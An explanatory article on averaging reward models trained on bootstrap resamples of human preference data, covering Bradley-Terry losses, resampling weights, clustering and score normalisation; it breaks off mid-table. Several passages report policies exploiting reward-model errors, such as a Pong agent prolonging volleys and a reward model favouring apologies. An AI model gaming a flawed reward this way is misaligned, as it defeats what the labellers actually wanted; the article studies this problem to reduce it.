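# Averaging reward models trained on bootstrap resamples of preference data

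## Learning a reward from comparisons

Reinforcement learning trains a program by trial and error. The program acts, a number called the reward measures how well it did, and training adjusts the program to collect more reward. The program's rule for choosing actions is called its policy. The reward for a video game is easy to write down because the game keeps score, but the reward for many other tasks is harder to specify. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a robot scrambling an egg. It is unclear what formula over the robot's sensors would capture a well-scrambled egg, though most people could watch two attempts and say which went better.

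Preference-based reinforcement learning builds on such judgements. People compare pairs of behaviours, a neural network (the reward model) learns to score the preferred ones higher, and the policy then trains on those scores. Developers of chat assistants use the same method. *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback* (Lambert, Gilbert and Zick, 2023) describes fitting a reward model to the pairwise preferences of many crowdworkers so that it can rate any piece of text, then tuning the language model using those ratings.

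A reward model fitted to limited data contains errors, and training a policy on its scores tends to exploit them. One remedy is to train several reward models, each on a different random resample of the comparisons, and reward the policy with the average of their scores. Which errors averaging can remove depends on how a single reward model is trained and how its errors arise.

### What a comparison records

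In robotics and games, people compare clips, which are short stretches of what the program observed and did. Christiano and colleagues used clips of one to two seconds. With language models, people compare responses to a prompt, and many methods treat the whole response as a single action (Liu, Shi and Sun, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, 2026).

Each answer enters the dataset as a triple of the first behaviour, the second behaviour and a label. The label is a pair of numbers that add up to one: (1, 0) if the person preferred the first behaviour, (0, 1) if they preferred the second, and (0.5, 0.5) if they found the two equally good. A tie pulls the two scores together, whereas a pair the person cannot compare is left out of the dataset and has no effect. *B-Pref* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2021), a benchmark with simulated labellers, follows the same convention. Language-model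 datasets often store just the prompt, the preferred response and the rejected one, in that order, so they need no separate label but cannot record ties.

### From scores to predicted answers

To learn from triples one needs a rule that turns scores into predictions about what a person will choose. The usual rule is the Bradley-Terry model, from 1952. Let R(A) be the reward model's total for behaviour A, which is the sum of the rewards at each step of a clip, or the single score of a response. Then

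P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(R(A) − R(B)))

The right-hand side is the logistic function of the difference in reward. Christiano and colleagues compare it to the Elo system in chess, where the gap between two ratings gives the odds of a win.

Suppose the reward model assigns rewards of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.9 to the three steps of clip A, and 0.1, 0.3 and 0.2 to the three steps of clip B. The totals are 1.6 and 0.6, a difference of 1, so the predicted chance that a person prefers A is about 73%. A difference of 0 would give 50%, and a difference of 3 would give about 95%.

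Training then makes the recorded answers as probable as it can. For one triple with label (μ₁, μ₂), the cross-entropy loss is

loss = −μ₁ ln P(A preferred to B) − μ₂ ln P(B preferred to A)

and training minimises the sum over all triples. If the person in the example chose A, the loss is −ln 0.73, or 0.31. If they chose B it is 1.31. The slope of the loss with respect to the difference in reward is P − μ₁, so the expected answer nudges the two totals apart with a weight of 0.27, while the surprising one pushes them the other way with a weight of 0.73. A tie gives a loss of 0.81, which falls until the two totals are equal.

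### Many rewards fit the same triples

The formula uses only differences between scores, so adding 10 to every score changes no prediction. For language models, the two responses in a triple always share a prompt, so one can even add a different constant for every prompt, as Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) point out in *Helping or Herding?*. These arbitrary constants don't harm a policy trained on one reward model, but they complicate averaging several.

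According to *When Your AIs Deceive You* (2024), unlimited comparison data is enough to determine the best policy if labellers see everything and choose exactly as the Bradley-Terry model assumes. Their choice probabilities then fix the total reward of every course of events up to one additive constant. More generally, *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) shows that several reward functions can fit even infinite data, and that this is harmless as long as all of them lead to the same result in the application at hand.

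Real datasets are finite, which leaves the reward much less determined. A thousand triples contain at most two thousand behaviours. The loss depends only on the scores of those behaviours, so two networks can agree on all of them and disagree about all the rest. Suppose that in a set of chat comparisons, the preferred response happened to be both more accurate and more apologetic. A reward model that tracks accuracy and one that tracks apologies would fit equally well, but they would disagree about a response that apologises and answers nothing. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that had come to give high scores to responses containing apologies.

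Eisenstein and colleagues measured how much reward models trained on the same data can differ. For each task and model size, they trained 25 reward models, varying only the random seeds and not resampling the data. On held-out comparisons of summaries, the 25 largest models averaged 71.4% accuracy, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. But when two reward models with different pretraining seeds scored the same 16 candidate summaries, their top choices differed more than half the time. Some of these disagreements could be between nearly equal summaries, but reward models from other pretraining runs also scored the top choices significantly lower than the model that had picked them.

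### Three sources of error

It pays to keep apart the ways in which a reward model can go wrong, because averaging does not treat them alike.

The learned reward depends partly on which triples the researchers happened to collect. Another thousand comparisons of the same kind would have produced a somewhat different network, and resampling is meant to imitate this variation. More data reduces it, though slowly. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) found that with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did hardly better than chance, and that beyond that point all of them improved with more data. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) varied the number of comparisons from 600 to 300,000 and measured the highest true reward that could be reached with each reward model. True reward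 means whatever the labellers care about or, in experiments like these two, the score of a large reward model that supplies the labels in their place. This maximum grew roughly in line with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons, a quantity that rises by only about 40% over that five-hundredfold increase.

Preference labels are also noisy, because people slip, lose patience and contradict themselves. The Bradley-Terry model already allows for a good deal of this on close pairs. When Aouad and colleagues drew 300,000 labels at random from the probabilities it implies, 33.6% differed from a strict ranking by the true reward. But careless answers are as common on obvious pairs as on close ones, so Christiano and colleagues assume that the person answers at random 10% of the time. The prediction becomes 0.9 × P + 0.05, which is 71% instead of 73% in the example above and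 never exceeds 95%. This matters most for lopsided pairs. With a reward difference of 10, a single slip adds about 3 to the loss instead of about 10. Lee and colleagues simulated various labellers, including some who flip one answer in ten, and found that two leading algorithms often performed poorly with labellers who could give wrong answers.

The last source is a reward model that cannot represent the true reward, or could but does not learn it. Sometimes the network is too small. Gao and colleagues left out two reward models with fewer than 3 million parameters because their accuracy was close to chance. More often the method's assumptions are wrong. It assumes that one function can represent what many people want, which Lambert and colleagues doubt. It assumes that all labellers choose by the same standard, but Liu and colleagues note that they differ in expertise, attention and values.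 It also assumes that a labeller weighs the whole clip evenly. One of the simulated labellers in *B-Pref* is short-sighted and discounts each earlier step by a factor of 0.9, so a moment ten steps before the end counts about a third as much as the last one. Such a labeller is biased in the same way every time, so collecting more labels would not remove the bias, and any resample of those labels would contain it too.

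Even perfect labels do not guarantee that the learned reward implies the right policy. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) constructs small decision problems in which a reward function reaches the lowest possible loss on every noiseless comparison of short segments, yet implies a different best policy from the true reward. This is consistent with the favourable case above, which relies on exact choice probabilities. Those probabilities carry information about how much better one segment is than another, whereas noiseless answers show only which is better.

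### What optimisation does to the errors

All this matters more because training moves the policy away from the kind of behaviour in the triples. Training raises the probability of whatever scores high, and Liu and colleagues stress that the resulting responses may have been rare in the dataset or missing from it, so good accuracy on the old comparisons guarantees little about accuracy on the new responses. Christiano and colleagues saw this in the game Pong. When they collected comparisons only at the start of training, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, which led to extremely long volleys.

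Write the learned reward as the true reward plus an error. Whoever picks the behaviour with the highest sum picks partly for true reward and partly for error. Gao and colleagues work out the simplest case, in which the two are independent and normally distributed. The expected true reward then rises with the learned reward at the rate

variance of true reward / (variance of true reward + variance of error)

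If the true reward and the reward model's error have equal variance, and the errors average zero, a response that scores two points above the mean is on average only one point better. More optimisation still helps in this case. But in the experiments the true reward first rose and then fell, which cannot happen in this simple case. Either the errors had a less well-behaved distribution or they depended on which responses the policy came to produce.

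Overoptimisation begins when further training or selection keeps raising the learned reward but lowers the true reward. It occurs with both common ways of using a reward model. Reinforcement learning updates the policy, while best-of-n sampling draws n responses from the unchanged policy and keeps the one the reward model scores highest.

Researchers measure how far a policy has moved from the starting policy with the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence. This is the average, over responses from the new policy, of the logarithm of the ratio of each response's new probability to its old one. For best-of-n, it is at most ln n − (n − 1)/n, which is about 1.8 for n = 16 and about 10 for n = 60,000. Gao and colleagues found that the gain in true reward from best-of-n follows d(α − βd), where d is the square root of the KL divergence and α and β depend on the reward model. The gain rises until d =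 α/(2β) and then falls.

The most common brake on reinforcement learning is a KL penalty, a charge on the policy for moving away from its starting distribution. The policy then maximises

average learned reward − λ × KL divergence from the starting policy

where a larger λ keeps it closer to home. The penalty corrects nothing in the reward model. In the experiments of Gao and colleagues it acted like stopping early, with the same true reward at a given distance whether or not the penalty was on, though they caution that this may depend on their settings. Eisenstein and colleagues add that one wants the policy to move away when the improvement is real, and they regard the penalty as a complement to better reward models.

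Averaging is an attempt to get a better reward model from the same triples. Bradley Efron introduced the bootstrap in 1979 to estimate from a single dataset how much a result would vary from one dataset to another. In 1996, Leo Breiman built bagging on it, fitting one model to each of several bootstrap resamples and averaging their outputs. Christiano and colleagues applied the idea to human preferences in 2017. Their method draws several new datasets of the original size from the collected triples, with replacement, and fits one reward model to each. It then puts the models' scores on a common scale, takes the mean, and trains the policy to maximize that mean.

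## Drawing the resampled datasets and fitting each model

A bootstrap resample of a dataset with five triples, a to e, is a list of five triples drawn at random, each put back before the next draw. One resample might be b, d, d, a, e, which includes d twice and omits c. Another might be c, a, c, e, c, which omits b and d. In bagging, each member of the ensemble is a reward model trained on its own resample.

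### The 2017 recipe

Christiano and colleagues trained three members unless they stated otherwise. Once people have labelled n triples, the steps for each member are:

1. Draw n triples at random from the n collected, with replacement.
2. Keep a fraction 1/e of the data (about 37%) apart as a validation set.
3. Train the member's network to minimise the cross-entropy loss plus c times the sum of its squared parameters. This second term is called an L2 penalty.
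4. Adjust c so that the validation loss stays between 1.1 and 1.5 times the training loss.

No member's training depends on another's.

The penalty discourages large parameters, which keeps the learned reward from fitting individual triples too closely. The right strength depends on the amount of data, which changes during a run, so step 4 adjusts the coefficient c by comparing validation loss with training loss. If the average training loss is 0.40 per triple, the validation loss should be between 0.44 and 0.60. At 0.70, the network has fit quirks of its resample that don't generalize to other triples, and c should increase. At 0.41, the penalty is probably too strong for the network to fit the data well, and c should decrease. For Atari games, the researchers added dropout, which switches off a random half of a layer's units at each training step.

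The loss uses the Bradley-Terry probability P, adjusted as before for one random answer in ten:

P′ = 0.9 × P + 0.05

This adjustment matters more when triples can repeat. About one triple in twelve occurs three or more times in a given resample, and some of those will be slips. If a slip occurs on a pair whose rewards differ by 10, the slope of the loss under the plain model is nearly 1 for each copy, so three copies pull the two totals together about three times as hard as one. With P′ the slope is below 0.001 per copy, so repetition hardly matters. For a difference of 3, the slope drops less, from 0.95 to 0.44. The adjustment also helps in step 4. Under the plain model, a network that memorised its triples could push the training loss towards zero and make the ratio meaningless. Since P′ never exceeds 0.95, the loss on a clear answer cannot fall below 0.05.

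Adding models to the ensemble takes more computing time but no more labels. For Atari, Christiano and colleagues estimated that a run cost about $25 in computing and that 5,000 labels cost about $36 at the US minimum wage. Their reward networks were small, with two layers of 64 units for the simulated robots.

### How much of the data each member sees

A single draw misses a given triple with probability 1 − 1/n. The draws are independent, so the chance that all n of them miss it is

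(1 − 1/n)ⁿ

The probability that a resample leaves out a given triple, (1 − 1/n)^n, is 0.328 for five triples and 0.3676 for 700. As n grows, ln(1 − 1/n) gets close to −1/n, so the logarithm of the probability, n ln(1 − 1/n), tends to −1 and the probability tends to 1/e, or about 0.3679.

In the robotics experiments, people supplied 700 labels. A resample of 700 triples contains about 443 distinct ones and misses about 257, give or take 8. A triple has a 40% chance (0.632 squared) of appearing in both of two members' resamples, so any two members share about 280 triples. It has a 5% chance (0.368 cubed) of appearing in none of three members' resamples, so three members together miss about 35 triples and use about 665 of the 700 labels.

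The validation set in step 2 is also 1/e of the data. Christiano and colleagues do not say whether each member's validation set consists of the triples its resample missed. That is the natural reading, because the fractions match and using those triples doesn't require withholding any labels from the resampling. They could instead have set 257 triples aside first and resampled the other 443. A member drawing 443 times from these would see only about 280 distinct triples, or two fifths of all the labels.

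This choice matters because the validation loss is used to adjust the penalty. The *preference comparisons* module in imitation, an open-source version of the method, draws the resample first and then, if the user asks for a validation set, splits one off from the resample at random. Copies of the same triple can therefore end up in both the training and validation sets. If a fifth of the entries go to validation, about 55% of them have a copy in the training data (the chance is 1 − e^−0.8). The validation loss is then too low, and a rule like step 4 would make the penalty too weak. Validating on the left-out triples avoids this problem.

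### Random weights in place of random draws

A triple that occurs twice in a resample contributes its loss twice. Drawing with replacement therefore amounts to multiplying each triple's loss by a random whole number. Write ℓᵢ for the loss on triple i and wᵢ for the number of times it occurs in a member's resample. The member minimises

w₁ℓ₁ + w₂ℓ₂ + … + wₙℓₙ

plus the penalty. The list b, d, d, a, e corresponds to the weights 1, 1, 0, 2, 1 for a to e. Each weight is 1 on average, so over many draws the weighted loss averages out to the ordinary loss on the full dataset. *New Insights into Bootstrapping for Bandits* (2018) uses the same property for weights that are not whole numbers. The members differ because each one minimises its own random version of that loss.

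Weights from other distributions also work, and the usual choices have mean 1 and variance 1. The variance controls how much the ensemble members differ. *Bootstrapping data arrays of arbitrary order* (Owen and Eckles, 2011) works this out for the simplest possible model, an average of independent numbers. For that model, the variance of the reweighted averages is proportional to the variance of the weights. When the weights have variance 1, it almost exactly matches the variance across freshly collected datasets.

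Four common schemes compare as follows for 700 triples. Excess kurtosis measures how much of the variance comes from rare, extreme weights, and is 0 for a normal distribution.

| Scheme | Possible weights | Distinct triples per member | Shared by two members | Seen by none of three | Excess kurtosis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drawing with replacement (multinomial) | 0, 1, 2, … adding up to n | 443 | 280 | 35 | about 1 |
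| Poisson | 0, 1, 2, … | 442 | 280 | 35 | 1 |
| Exponential (Bayesian bootstrap) | any positive number | 700 | 700 | 0 | 6 |
| 0 or 2 | 0 and 2, equally likely | 350 | 175 | 88 | −2 |

Giving each triple an independent Poisson weight is nearly equivalent to drawing with replacement. In an ordinary resample of n triples, each triple has n chances of being picked, each with probability 1/n, so its count follows a binomial distribution. For large n, this approaches the Poisson distribution with mean 1, which gives 0 and 1 a probability of about 37% each, 2 about 18% and 3 about 6%. The only real difference is that independent Poisson weights need not add up to n. For 700 triples, the total is typically within about 26 of 700.

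Exponential weights come from the Bayesian bootstrap, which Donald Rubin proposed in 1981. Every triple has some influence on every member, though about one in ten has a weight below 0.1. This leaves no triples for validation, so a recipe with a rule like step 4 would have to set some aside beforehand.

The last row is the scheme Gleave and Irving (2022) used in *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models* to fine-tune ensembles of language models on comparisons of summaries. For each ensemble member, they independently gave each triple a weight of 2 or 0 with equal probability. Since all the triples a member keeps have the same weight, it trains on a random half of the data, or about 46,400 of the 92,858 comparisons in their full training set.

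Keeping half of the triples gives about the same effective sample size as keeping 63%. This standard measure is the square of the sum of the weights divided by the sum of their squares. A weight with mean 1 and variance 1 has a mean square of 2, so the effective size is about n/2 in every row of the table. An average over the 443 unevenly weighted triples of an ordinary resample is about as precise as one over 350 equally weighted triples. This argument applies to averages, but a neural network may well learn something from a triple with a small weight that it could not learn if that triple were left out. Only experiments can show whether the variety among members is worth the lost data. Owen and Eckles find that 0-or-2 weights, which have the lowest possible kurtosis, give the steadiest estimates of variance, but that the differences between weights are small.

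Eckles and Kaptein (2014) note in *Thompson sampling with the online bootstrap* that for most estimators weights of 0 and 1 would work as well as 0 and 2, because only relative weights matter. A reward model with a fixed L2 penalty is an exception, because halving every weight halves the loss but not the penalty, which has the same effect as doubling c. The feedback in step 4 would correct for this, but a fixed c would not.

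Gleave and Irving drew their weights during the first pass through the data and reused them in every later pass. Reusing them is essential because, with new coin tosses in each pass, a member would have missed only one triple in 32 after five passes, and its training loss would have averaged out to the loss on the full dataset. The members would then have differed little more than members trained on the same data in a different order.

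### When labels keep arriving

Christiano and colleagues collected labels while the policy trained, so n grew during training instead of staying fixed, as assumed so far. In the robotics tasks, 175 of the 700 comparisons showed the behaviour of an untrained policy. A resample of those 175 contains only about 111 distinct triples, so the first reward models had little data to learn from. The Atari runs began with 500 such comparisons, and the labelling rate then fell, to about half its initial value after 5 million frames.

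On Atari, Christiano and colleagues looped over only the latest 3,000 labels in training. They wanted new labels to keep enough influence, since these can reflect a change in the policy's behaviour. By the end of a run with 5,500 labels, the first 2,500 were no longer used. A resample of the full window would contain about 1,900 distinct triples. The researchers do not explain how they combined the moving window and drawing with replacement.

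One option, used in the imitation library, is to draw a fresh resample of the whole stored dataset for every member whenever new labels arrive, and to continue training from the member's current parameters. This is simple, but it makes the members more alike over time. A triple that one resample missed has a 63% chance of appearing in the next, and after five rounds the chance that a member has still not trained on it is below 1%. The members then differ mainly over the newest labels. Restarting each network from scratch would prevent this but would take much more compute.

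The other option is to draw a weight for each member when a triple arrives and never change it. *Efficient Online Bootstrapping for Large Scale Learning* (2013) explains that Poisson weights suit this well because they can be drawn without knowing how many examples will follow. Exact resampling from a stream is possible but is more complex and takes more computation. *A Tutorial on Thompson Sampling* (2017), an introduction to a method for choosing actions under uncertainty, treats the Poisson weight as the number of copies of an observation in a member's own hypothetical history. Such weights would also work with a moving window, since each label could keep its weights until it drops out. Eckles and Kaptein use coin tosses instead, so that only half the members on average need updating for each new observation, rather than all of them as with exponential weights.

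Neither option corrects for how the 2017 method chose its questions. It generated ten times as many candidate pairs as it needed and showed people those on which the members' predictions varied most. Later triples therefore depended on the members, which were trained on earlier triples, but the bootstrap treats a dataset as independent draws from one source. Resampling still makes the members differ, but their spread does not reliably estimate how much the reward would change with a newly collected dataset.

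### Triples that belong together

Triples can also depend on one another. A labeller who ranks four responses to one prompt produces six triples, and if they misread the prompt, all six may be wrong. The imitation code cuts clips from recorded runs with replacement, so the same few seconds can occur in several triples. Its documentation suggests recording more steps than necessary to limit this.

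Both Christiano et al. and Gleave and Irving resampled individual triples, which treats those six triples as six separate pieces of evidence. The chance that a resample misses all six is e^−6, or 0.25%. Each member then trains on nearly every prompt, so the ensemble gives little idea of how the reward would have changed with other prompts. Validation suffers too, because when a triple from such a group is left out, there is a more than 99% chance that at least one of the other five is in the training data.

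The cluster bootstrap draws whole groups. *Nonparametric bootstrap methods for interval estimation* sets out the steps for repeated diagnostic tests on the same animals, and the same steps work for preference data. With K prompts, each resample is made by drawing K prompts with replacement and including all of a prompt's triples each time it is drawn. Each member sees no triples from about 37% of the prompts. The resamples vary in size because some prompts have more triples than others. If the resample is expressed as weights, all of a prompt's triples share one random weight.

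*An Introspective Comparison of Random Forest-Based Classifiers* (Karpievitch, Hill and colleagues, 2009) compared resampling whole people with resampling single spectra, using mass spectra with several from each person. It used random forests, which combine the votes of many decision trees, each grown on a bootstrap resample. In simulations, the two methods classified new cases about equally accurately, but when single spectra were resampled, the error rates estimated from left-out data were far too low. On real spectra from 38 people, both methods had a median accuracy of 100% over 100 random splits, but fifth-percentile accuracy was 83% when resampling people and 100% when resampling spectra.

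Grouping thus made the error estimate accurate without improving the predictions. In the 2017 recipe, the error estimate also sets the L2 penalty, so an estimate that is too low could make the reward models themselves somewhat worse. Decision trees are very different from reward models, though, so this is only a reasonable guess.

Triples may share both a prompt and an annotator. If each prompt goes to a single annotator, prompts are nested within annotators, and the common practice is to resample annotators and keep everything they labelled. If several annotators label each prompt, Owen and Eckles draw one weight for every annotator and one for every prompt, then weight each observation by the product of the two. The same method could be used for shared clips. In their example of about 100 million Netflix film ratings, ordinary resampling captures about 1/56,200 of the variance of the average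 rating that is due to differences between films, and 1/646 of the part due to differences between raters. Product weights overstate the variance, which is the safer error, typically by no more than a factor of three.

Product weights, however, reduce how much of the data each reward model can learn from. With Poisson weights, a triple survives only if neither of its two weights is zero, which leaves each member about 40% of the data. With 0-or-2 weights, it is 25%. Exponential weights keep every triple but give many of them very little weight. Resampling is also difficult when there are few groups. If five annotators each supplied a fifth of the labels, a resample of annotators would include 3.4 of them on average, and some members would be trained on labels from only two people. Such a project would do better to resample prompts, though its ensemble would then not measure how much the reward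 depends on who did the labelling.

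## Putting the models on one scale and averaging them

The reward models' scores can differ in both zero point and unit size, as Celsius and Fahrenheit readings do. Differences in zero point are usually harmless when the scores are averaged, but differences in unit size can change which behaviour scores highest.

### Where zero lies

Each member's scores for a prompt contain an arbitrary constant. With clips, the constant can apply to every step, since it raises the totals of two equally long clips by the same amount. Call the members' constants for one prompt C₁ to Cₖ. The mean score of response A then contains the term

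(C₁ + C₂ + … + Cₖ) / k

and so does the mean score of response B. The term drops out when one mean is subtracted from the other. The constants can move all the means for a prompt up or down together, but they cannot change the ranking or the gaps.

Adding a constant to every reward for a prompt also leaves the best policy under a KL penalty unchanged. *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models* (Wang, Nagpal and colleagues, 2024) starts from the standard result that, with a penalty of weight λ, the best policy multiplies each response's original probability by a factor proportional to e^(reward/λ). The added constant multiplies all these factors equally, so the responses keep the same relative probabilities.

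The minimum and the median, which some ensembles use instead of the mean, lack this protection. In the table below, the first two members score A two points above B, and the third scores A one point below B. Only the constants differ between rows.

| Constants added | Scores of A | Scores of B | Mean | Median | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3, 3, 2 | 1, 1, 3 | A (2.67 to 1.67) | A (3 to 1) | A (2 to 1) |
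| −10 to the third member | 3, 3, −8 | 1, 1, −7 | A (−0.67 to −1.67) | A (3 to 1) | B (−7 to −8) |
| +10 to the first, −10 to the second | 13, −7, 2 | 11, −9, 3 | A (2.67 to 1.67) | B (3 to 2) | A (−7 to −9) |

In the second row, the minimum depends only on the third member because its scores are all low. In the third row, the same member determines the median because its scores lie between those of the other two.

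Eisenstein and colleagues, who wanted to compare several such rules, therefore added a penalty to the loss for each triple:

η × (score of the preferred response + score of the rejected response)²

with η = 0.01. Scores of 3 and 1 incur a penalty of 0.16. Scores of 1 and −1 incur none and predict the same 88% preference, so the network can remove the penalty without losing accuracy. (The published formula has a plus sign in a quantity to be maximised, which would favour large sums, but the text describes a pull towards zero.) The penalty acts only on prompts in the training data, and for new prompts one has to hope that the centring carries over. Reward models trained on ratings of single responses, such as whether a summary is factual, don't need it, because those ratings fix the zero.

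Another fix is to take each member's score for a response and subtract its score for a reference response to the same prompt. Wang and colleagues do this because they pass scores through a curved function before adding them up, and any curved function is sensitive to the constants. For harmlessness, their reference was a stock refusal. For helpfulness, they sampled 64 responses per prompt from the starting policy and used an estimate of the 85th percentile of their scores as the reference score. They were combining reward models for two different qualities, but the subtraction would work equally well for members of an ensemble.

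### When episodes can end early

The constants start to matter when the policy can influence how many steps it gets. Suppose a robot can finish a task in 50 steps, which is worth 10 points, or wander about for 200 steps, which is worth nothing. A constant of +0.1 per step adds 5 points to finishing and 20 to wandering, so wandering scores higher, 20 to 15. With a constant of −0.1, finishing scores higher, 5 to −20. Both constants fit comparisons of equal-length clips equally well, and Lee and colleagues also compare only segments of equal length. Averaging the members averages their constants too, so the result still contains an arbitrary constant.

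*DERAIL* (Freire, Gleave and colleagues, 2020) includes a small test for this problem. An agent can alternate between two states until time runs out or move to a third state that ends the episode. Each step is worth +1 in one version and −1 in the other. The researchers tested three implementations of GAIL, a method that trains a policy to imitate demonstrations. Two matched the expert when it was right to continue but did worse than random when it was right to stop. The third had the opposite bias. *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (2020) reports the same pattern. With all-positive rewards, agents failed to learn the tasks and every episode ran to the time limit. With all-negative rewards, agents ended episodes early even when this meant failing. Both papers study learning from demonstrations, but the bias comes from the sign of the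 learned reward, so a reward learned from comparisons should be just as vulnerable.

Christiano and colleagues removed all variable-length episodes. A simulated robot that fell over received a penalty and carried on, and the Atari agents got no signal that a game had ended. They did this because the rule for ending an episode gives away information about the task. The change also makes the constants harmless, since every policy collects the same number of them.

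A language model's response usually gets a single score, so the constant is added only once, whatever the response's length. Comparing scores across prompts causes trouble, for instance when someone discards every response below a fixed threshold. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) notes that a single score has no meaning as a probability and recommends a separate calibration step for such uses. The average of several members' scores has the same limitation.

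### Why the size of a unit differs

In principle, the logistic function fixes the unit of reward. A reward difference of 1 means a 73% preference and a difference of 2 means 88%, so doubling all rewards changes the predictions. If people chose A over B in 73 of 100 comparisons, only a difference of about 1 would fit.

Preference datasets seldom contain 100 judgements of the same pair. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) contrasts them with the data behind a ranking of 130 language models, which used more than 1.7 million comparisons, an average of over 26,000 per model. In reward modelling, each response is typically compared only once. If A won that one comparison, the loss is 0.31 when A's reward is 1 higher than B's, 0.05 when it is 3 higher and 0.007 when it is 5 higher, and it keeps falling as the difference grows. Contradictory answers on similar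 pairs limit the difference, but a large network can often fit them individually. The unit of the reward scale then depends on the L2 penalty and on when training stops.

Perfectly consistent answers determine only an ordering, so they don't fix the reward's unit. Multiplying a reward by any positive number, which Skalse and colleagues call positive linear scaling, leaves the ordering unchanged. This applies to many experiments with simulated labellers, including those in which Christiano and colleagues always labelled the clip with the higher game score as preferred.

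When labellers answer inconsistently, the unit also depends on how noisy the labels are. Lee and colleagues simulate this noise with a rationality constant β that multiplies the true reward inside the logistic function. At β = 0 the labeller chooses at random, and the choices become deterministic as β grows. A labeller with twice the β gives the same answers as one who cares twice as much about everything, so a reward model can't separate the two.

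Resampling adds to the differences in scale between members, because each member's resample contains a slightly different number of contradictory preferences. If A-like clips beat B-like clips in 73 of 100 triples, resamples of those triples will typically contain between 69 and 77 wins, and the best-fitting difference in score ranges from 0.80 to 1.21. The 2017 recipe can widen the spread further if each member's L2 penalty depends on its own validation loss, because members with stronger penalties will tend to have smaller scores.

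Here is how this can distort the mean. Suppose three members give the following differences between A and B, and that the third member's scores are generally five times as spread out as the others':

+1, +1, −5

The raw mean is −1, so B ranks higher, although two of the three members score A higher. Dividing the third member's scores by five gives +1, +1 and −1, which average +0.33, so A ranks higher.

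Lee and colleagues limit the problem by passing each of their three reward models' outputs through the tanh function, which keeps the reward for a single step between −1 and 1. This stops any one step from dominating, but the models' scales can still differ. Over a clip of 50 steps, two totals can differ by almost 100, and one model's rewards may span the whole range while another's stay between −0.1 and 0.1.

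### Normalise, then average

Christiano and colleagues normalise each member separately and then take the mean. Normalising usually means

normalised score = (score − member's mean score) / member's standard deviation

so that every member has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. They also give the resulting reward a mean of 0 and a fixed standard deviation, which was 1 in the robotics tasks and 0.05 in the Atari games.

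This last scaling has an effect of its own, because a mean of several normalised members varies less than each member does. If three members have a standard deviation of 1 and every pair has a correlation of ρ, the variance of their mean is

(1 + 2ρ) / 3

With ρ = 0.5, the averaged reward has a standard deviation of 0.82. Scaling it back up to 1 keeps the reward's overall strength the same when members disagree. Disagreement then affects only the proportions of what makes up the reward. Differences between behaviours that all members capture make up a larger share of the averaged reward than of any single member's reward.

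The researchers describe the scale in Atari as arbitrary, since they use the reward model only to compare sums of rewards over steps. They chose 0.05 to keep the training settings that work for the games' real scores. Adjusting the learning rates and the entropy bonus (a small reward for varying the policy's choices) would have had the same effect.

Changing the scale of the rewards changes the result of training unless the other settings are adjusted to match. With a KL penalty of weight λ, training multiplies a response's relative probability by e^(reward/λ), so doubling the reward has the same effect as halving λ. If λ is 0.5 and one response scores 1 point higher than another, its probability relative to the other rises by a factor of e², or about 7. If normalising doubles the scores, the factor becomes e⁴, or about 55. An experiment that compares a normalised ensemble with a single raw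 reward model at the same λ therefore partly measures a difference in scale. It would be fairer to compare the policies at the same KL divergence.

### What normalising costs

A member's scale sometimes reflects how much it has learned. Suppose a member has learned almost nothing, so its scores differ by about 0.02 between behaviours and it predicts 50.5% for nearly every pair. It would have almost no influence on a raw mean, but normalising inflates its noise until it counts as much as a member that has learned the task well. This is most likely early in training, when there are few triples.

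Normalising removes only a member's general level of confidence. In the example above, the third member's −5 shrinks because that member's score differences are large in general. If its scores were usually as spread out as the others' and the −5 was exceptional, the −5 would hardly affect its standard deviation, and B would still win.

One could keep the useful part by fitting a single multiplier for each member on its left-out triples. An overconfident member would predict those triples badly at its original scale, so its multiplier would be less than 1. A member that has learned nothing would get a multiplier close to zero. With 700 labels, each member has about 257 left-out triples, which should be enough to estimate one number. The drawback is that the 2017 recipe seems to use these same triples to set the L2 penalty.

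The statistics also depend on the behaviour used to compute them, and Christiano and colleagues do not specify that behaviour. Suppose one member mainly tracks whether a robot is upright and another mainly tracks its speed. An untrained robot keeps falling over and its speed stays low, so the standard deviations might be 4 for the first member and 1 for the second. Later the robot stands reliably but its speed varies, and the standard deviations might be 0.5 and 2. Dividing by the standard deviation gives the first member a quarter of the second's weight at the start and four times its weight later. The averaged reward has changed although neither network has, and small wobbles now affect it more. Keeping the original statistics avoids this drift, but they become outdated whenever the networks train on new labels.

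With language models, the arbitrary constant in a member's scores for each prompt can inflate the standard deviation used to scale them. Suppose a member's scores have a standard deviation of 1 among responses to the same prompt, and its constants have a standard deviation of 3 across prompts. The total standard deviation is then √10, or about 3.2, and dividing by it cuts the member's influence to less than a third of what it should be. Subtracting each prompt's mean before computing the standard deviation solves this.

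### Rewards, probabilities or votes

Members' opinions can also be combined after turning their scores into predicted preferences. The results differ, and the Bradley-Terry model shows how. Nathan Lambert (2025), in the book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, writes the model in terms of a strength for each response, equal to e^reward, and the odds of A beating B are the ratio of the two strengths:

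odds = e^(R(A) − R(B))

In a Bradley-Terry model, the odds that one response is preferred to another are the exponential of the difference between their rewards. Averaging the unnormalised rewards of k models averages these exponents, so the combined odds are the geometric mean of the members' odds. The result is also a Bradley-Terry model.

If three members predict A with probabilities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.6, their odds are 9, 1.5 and 1.5. The product of the odds is 20.25, and its cube root is 2.73, which corresponds to a probability of 0.73. The ordinary mean of the probabilities is 0.70. The gap is small, but it grows when one member is extreme. The table also includes the earlier example with differences of +1, +1 and −5.

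| Rule | Probabilities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.6 | Differences of +1, +1 and −5 |
|---|---|---|
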